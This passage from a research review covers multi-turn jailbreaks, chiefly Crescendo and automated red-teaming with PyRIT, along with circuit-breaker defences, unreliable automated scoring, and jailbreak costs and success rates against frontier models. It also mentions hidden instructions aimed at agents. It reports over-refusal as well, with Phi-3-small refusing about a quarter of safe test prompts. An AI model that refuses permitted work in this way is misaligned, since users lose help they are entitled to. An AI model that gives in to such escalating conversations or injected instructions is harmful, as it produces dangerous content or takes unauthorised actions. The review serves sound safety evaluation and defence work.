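The tasks varied in difficulty. If PAIR had a 40% chance of breaking each task on every attempt, it would break more than 99% of them within ten attempts, but it broke only 38 of the 50 (76%). On those 38 tasks, it succeeded in 200 of 380 attempts (53%). Crescendomation succeeded in 281 of 490 attempts (57%) on the 49 tasks it broke, so its lead on GPT-4 seems to come mainly from breaking more tasks. On Gemini Pro, it was also far more reliable, succeeding in 83% of attempts on the tasks it broke, compared with 41% for PAIR on the tasks PAIR broke. A defender who cares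 about particular harms needs the results for each task, which these overall rates don't provide.

### Defences and disclosure

Russinovich and colleagues tested two defences on GPT-4, again with 15 tasks. Self-Reminder and Goal Prioritization both wrap every user message in extra text instructing the model to put safety and ethics first. Both lowered Crescendomation's success rate on some tasks, particularly the harder ones, and made little difference to others. When the team raised the limits on turns and backtracks from 10 to 20, the success rate partly recovered, and the attack succeeded on one task where Self-Reminder had previously blocked it. The team reports these results only in a chart, without an average, so the overall benefit is hard to state.

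Such reminders have a weakness against Crescendo because they prompt the model to consider the safety of a message that, on its own, may only be a request to make four lines rhyme.

The researchers told OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft about the attack three months before publication and gave them examples and the tool. None of the companies asked for a delay, and one worked with the researchers to improve its filters. Microsoft changed the technology behind its Copilot assistants and adapted its input filters to read the earlier conversation as well as the latest prompt. It said this made Crescendo significantly less effective even with the existing detectors, but published no figures. Microsoft also described a separate AI system, trained on examples of attacks, that checks prompts and outputs from outside the conversation.

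The published attack needs a target that remembers earlier turns, and the automated version also needs programmatic access to it. Neither requirement protects an ordinary chatbot. Russinovich and Salem (2025) wrote in *Crescendo* that they knew of no defences against multi-turn jailbreaks apart from output filters. That claim is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's own account of its input filters. An output filter can check the final text regardless of how the conversation led to it, but it works less well for misinformation because a false article may look much like a true one.

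## What tests with these attacks show about safeguards, 2024 to 2026

### The Phi-3 tests

In April 2024 Microsoft released Phi-3, a family of small language models, after putting it through what the company calls a "break-fix" cycle. The AI Red Team attacked a candidate version, a separate team trained the model further to fix the weaknesses, and the red team attacked the retrained version. The two teams repeated this several times.

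The tests covered 15 categories of harm, among them hate speech, phishing and false election information. In its paper on PyRIT, Microsoft describes two kinds of adversary, each with single prompts and with conversations:

| Adversary | Single prompt | Conversation (5 or 8 turns) |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled | Asks directly | PyRIT's attacker model keeps asking |
| Intermediate | Uses encodings such as Base64 and well-known public jailbreaks | Testers escalate as in Crescendo, or first get the model used to answering "yes" |

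Testers ran the conversations in the bottom right cell by hand, so the Phi-3 results provide no evidence about PyRIT's automated Crescendo. The conversations PyRIT ran imitated only the less skilled adversary.

After several rounds, the models produced 75% less harmful content on average, according to Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024). The harm rates behind that average are high because the red team wrote its prompts to provoke harmful responses, so they don't show how often an ordinary user would get one. The relative drop is more informative, but Microsoft measured it on prompts the red team had used, and the red team's findings also shaped the training data, so part of the improvement may not carry over to new attacks. However, testers checked PyRIT's scores by hand and corrected them where necessary, which makes the results more trustworthy than those from a fully automated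 run.

Refusal training also led to refusals of safe prompts. On XSTest, a public set of 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the unsafe prompts but also 26.4% of the safe ones. Meta's Llama 3 refused fewer unsafe prompts (81.5%) but only 2.4% of the safe ones.

The red team tested a later model, Phi-3.5-MoE, by hand in English, Chinese, Dutch and Spanish. In all four languages, the model usually refused direct requests and withstood common jailbreaks. Role-play over several turns still got it to produce harmful content in each language, so single-prompt tests alone would have made the model look much safer than it was.

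### What automation leaves to people

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 products in over 80 operations. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, the team credits PyRIT with finding serious weaknesses faster and covering more kinds of attack than people could by hand. The team still relies on people to decide which risks matter, design attacks on whole systems, and recognize new kinds of harm. In one operation, testers wrote prompts by hand and combined several weaknesses in an application to extract private user data.

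Scoring has limits too. The team found that language models can judge simple matters, such as whether a response contains hate speech, but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and chemical or biological weapons, where the team had to ask specialists. This is a problem for automated testing because a wrong verdict about weapons matters more than one about a rude joke. Some questions also lack a clear scoring criterion. For example, the team tested how chatbots respond to people who are grieving or thinking of harming themselves, but was still working out with psychologists and doctors what an acceptable answer looks like.

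### Crescendo against circuit breakers

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (July 2025), Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues used PyRIT to test a defence called "circuit breakers". They attacked two versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, one with ordinary safety training and one with added circuit breakers.

A language model represents each word or part of a word internally as a list of numbers (4,096 in this model). Circuit-breaker training changes these numbers for harmful text so that they no longer resemble the original model's. When the model starts a harmful answer, its output then tends to turn into nonsense. The method's developers had reported that it cut the average success rate of single-turn attacks to 3.8%.

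Bullwinkel and colleagues chose ten harmful objectives that the model with circuit breakers refused when asked directly. For each objective, they ran 20 automated Crescendo attacks against both that model and the original, with PyRIT's usual limits of ten turns and ten backtracks. PyRIT counted 64.2% of attempts against the original model as successful, and 54.2% against the model with circuit breakers.

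The defence helped much more on some objectives than on others. On one, the attack success rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1%, while on another it rose from 52.9% to 62.5%. With 20 runs per objective, every rate should be a multiple of 5%, but 18 of the 20 published rates are not, so some runs seem to be missing from the count. For example, 7.1% would fit one success in 14 runs. With fewer than 200 runs per model, the ten-point difference between the two overall rates could be due to chance.

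To find out why the defence failed, the team trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell harmful from harmless text using only the models' internal activity. They trained the probes on single prompts with their responses. The probes were right on more than 99% of examples they had not seen.

The team then applied the probes to the last response in each of five successful Crescendo conversations, varying only how much of the earlier conversation the model received with it. The probes usually classified far more of the response as harmful when the model received only the last turn than when it received two or more. With the full conversation, they classified most of the response as harmless. When the team replaced the conversation with the objective alone, the share classified as harmful rose sharply again.

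Suppose the railway chatbot from the earlier examples had a circuit breaker against cat poems. If a user simply asked it to "write a poem about a cat", the model's internal activity would resemble its activity for forbidden text, and the breaker would trip. But if the model wrote the same four-line poem after a long conversation about station animals, its internal activity would look like its activity for railway history, so the breaker would not trip.

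The explanation is plausible, but the probes may have detected something other than harm. They were trained on single exchanges, and the researchers acknowledge that any difference between a single exchange and a long conversation could have affected the results. All five conversations were also successful attacks, and without failed ones for comparison, it is hard to know whether the harmless-looking activity caused the success or occurs in any long conversation.

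In a further test, Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted each conversation, including the model's replies, into a single user prompt. The probes gave almost the same results and the attack generally still worked, which complicates the Crescendo paper's claim that models give special weight to text they have written themselves. Hiding the earlier replies from the model made the last response look more harmful in some cases but changed little in others. The content of the earlier text seems to matter more than who wrote it.

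### Scorer error

Bullwinkel and colleagues gave PyRIT's scorer written criteria for each objective, but its judgments of success still sometimes differed from theirs. They therefore carried out the five attacks for the internal analysis by hand to make sure the attacks met the criteria. The 64.2% and 54.2% figures come from the automated scorer, so they include its errors.

Microsoft's Crescendo example about lock picking shows how such errors arise. The scorer's comment lists the coverage of history, modern tools and ethical practice as strengths of the response, though none of these was the objective. A scorer can evidently count a long, well-organised answer on the right topic as a success even when it doesn't provide what was requested.

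Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, measured how much the choice of judge matters. They ran five multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful tasks, first with each attack's own judge and then counting only successes that three different judges accepted. They also compared each attack's usual budget with a common limit of ten exchanges and no restarts. Besides Crescendo and Chain of Attack, the test included Foot-in-the-Door, which builds on small acts of compliance, and ActorBreaker and X-Teaming, which can switch to a new approach when one fails. The success rates on GPT-4o are per task:

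| Attack | Own budget, own judge | Ten exchanges, own judge | Own budget, three judges | Ten exchanges, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |

Crescendo rises from fourth place in the first column to first in the last. Foot-in-the-Door loses four fifths of its successes, almost entirely because of how the responses were judged. Three judges who agree can still be wrong, and they may reject some real successes. But the success rate for the same responses dropped from 87% to 18%, so an attack success rate means little unless the reader knows who judged it.

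### Conversation or extra attempts

Microsoft says in its June 2026 documentation that multi-turn attacks tend to produce harm "more reliably than single-turn ones" but require more requests. The extra requests alone could explain the greater reliability, whether or not the prompts build on each other.

*AutoAdv* (2025) reports that its automated attack succeeded 86% of the time over five turns and 35% of the time with one, and attributes the difference to gradual steering and feedback. But extra attempts alone could explain most of the gain. Five independent attempts at 35% each would succeed at least once in 1 − 0.65⁵ = 88% of cases, though five real single-turn attempts would probably do somewhat worse because tasks differ in difficulty.

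The same calculation weakens the circuit-breaker comparison. One Crescendo run in PyRIT can send up to 20 prompts, and 20 independent attempts, each with a 3.8% chance of success, would succeed at least once 54% of the time. The match with the measured 54.2% is a coincidence, because successful runs stop early, Crescendo's opening prompts aren't real attempts at the objective, and the 3.8% comes from other attacks and tasks. Even so, the gap between 3.8% and 54.2% can't by itself prove that the conversation, rather than the number of attempts, gets past the defence.

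*MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, offers better evidence because it compares conversations and single prompts with the same harmful aims, at one attempt each. Conversations succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. However, one attempt at a six-turn conversation still uses six prompts. The benchmark also groups its conversations by how many turns they needed to succeed, which suggests that they had already worked on some model. The single prompts also came from a different tool.

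*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) makes a stricter comparison by keeping the number of calls to the target roughly equal. PAIR gets up to five queries per task, and each multi-turn attack gets one conversation of up to five turns. If anything, this favours PAIR, because it can use all five queries to pursue the objective directly, while a gradual attack uses some of its turns for preparation.

Budgets also matter when comparing multi-turn attacks with each other. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the limit of ten exchanges more than halved ActorBreaker's success rate on GPT-4o but did not lower Crescendo's. Much of ActorBreaker's strength had come from starting again with a new approach. When the researchers swapped parts between attacks, Crescendo's method of writing each prompt in response to the conversation so far was the most valuable component. This is hard to explain if extra turns only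 give an attacker more attempts.

A middle position is that the context matters, but spreading it over several turns doesn't. *M2S* (2025) describes ways to condense successful multi-turn jailbreaks into single prompts that keep much of their effect. This fits the finding that pasted conversations still work. On this view, a conversation is mainly a convenient way to build up the right context, because the target writes half of it. The evidence seems to favour this position, and extra attempts seem to account for a good part of the published gaps. If so, a filter should read all the text in the model's context, whether it arrived in one message or several.

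### Where safeguards stood in late 2026

*Lessons*, co-written by Mark Russinovich, first author of the Crescendo paper, advises developers to assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output. Safety training makes jailbreaks "more difficult, but by no means impossible". The argument rests partly on a theoretical result that, for any output a model has some chance of producing, a long enough prompt exists that will elicit it. The result doesn't establish how hard that prompt is to find, and it applies to the model alone, without any filters around it. The paper's practical advice is to make attacks take more resources than they are worth to the attacker.

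By that standard, the best safeguards have improved a great deal. In May 2024 the British government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, found leading chatbots highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. In December 2025 the government announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak (one that works for many different requests) had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

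In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. In May its red team got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT after about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Needing six hours of work by government specialists is an obstacle for most people, but not for a well-funded group.

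Safeguards vary by developer and by type of misuse. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the institute's red team said that some developers' models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. Companies have concentrated on preventing certain kinds of misuse, so a model that firmly refuses to help with weapons may still be easy to push into abusive language.

FAR.AI, a research organisation, estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted its attacks, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Two months earlier, its *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that low-skilled attackers could bypass the safeguards of the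 Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time. A public jailbreak written for the model's previous version still worked unchanged.

A test by the data company Scale found a similar spread. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports results for six models on 1,849 single-turn prompts about cyberattacks. A model with openly available weights did worst, with 44% harmful responses. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two were under 1%. Because the test used only single prompts, the low figures don't show how the models would handle a long conversation.

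Gray Swan, a security company, tests models with single-turn and multi-turn attacks that it collects in public contests. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that one attempt succeeds. In the November 2026 figures, attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 50 of them for an even chance of success against the first model and about 12 against the second.

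There are fewer recent results for Crescendo itself. Under the strictest conditions set by Zhang and colleagues, it succeeded on 67.3% of tasks with GPT-4o but only 18.3% with GPT-5, where X-Teaming reached 25.2%. The researchers note that these figures may reflect classifiers and monitors around a commercial model as well as its training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes using blocking safeguards and monitoring on top of the model's training. Outside testers can't easily tell which layer stopped an attack, so the drop from GPT-4o to GPT-5 can't be credited to better refusal training alone.

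Like the Phi-3 tests, some newer ones check whether safeguards get in the way of ordinary users. *Toward a safer future*, published by Artificial Analysis on 1 December 2026, introduced an index that covers both harmful and harmless requests. It scores models on refusing the harmful ones, including under common adversarial techniques, and on answering the harmless ones, so a model can't score well by refusing everything.

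### PyRIT and agents

Many AI products are now agents, which use a language model to operate other software and can read web pages, send messages and make purchases. Gray Swan's public contests now include attacks on agents. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a competition in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent will come across while working. According to the company's chief executive, clever contestants in 2024 could usually jailbreak even the best-protected chatbots within about a day. Models have become much more robust since then, and attacks on agents take more technical skill to set up.

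PyRIT is less suited to this kind of target. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) rates it highly for automated conversations, scoring and record-keeping, but finds that it evaluates only what an agent writes. Suppose the railway chatbot can also issue refunds, and an attacker persuades it to refund a ticket that was never bought. PyRIT would record the reply "your refund is on its way", but not whether any money had moved. An agent could also make the payment and then politely refuse in its reply, which a scorer that checks only the reply would count as a successful defence.

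The Alliance found that PyRIT has no built-in way to follow an agent's internal state or to test several agents working together. PyRIT can hold long conversations, but it has no tool for detecting gradual changes in an agent's behaviour over a long task. Testers can fill some of these gaps by connecting PyRIT to the agent's activity logs or to a simulated environment, which takes considerable engineering. They also need the expertise to choose the attacker model, write the objectives and interpret the results.

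The Alliance's June 2026 report uses component names such as `CrescendoOrchestrator`, which PyRIT's developers replaced in version 0.10 in 2025. Some of the report's criticisms may therefore apply to an older version of the toolkit.
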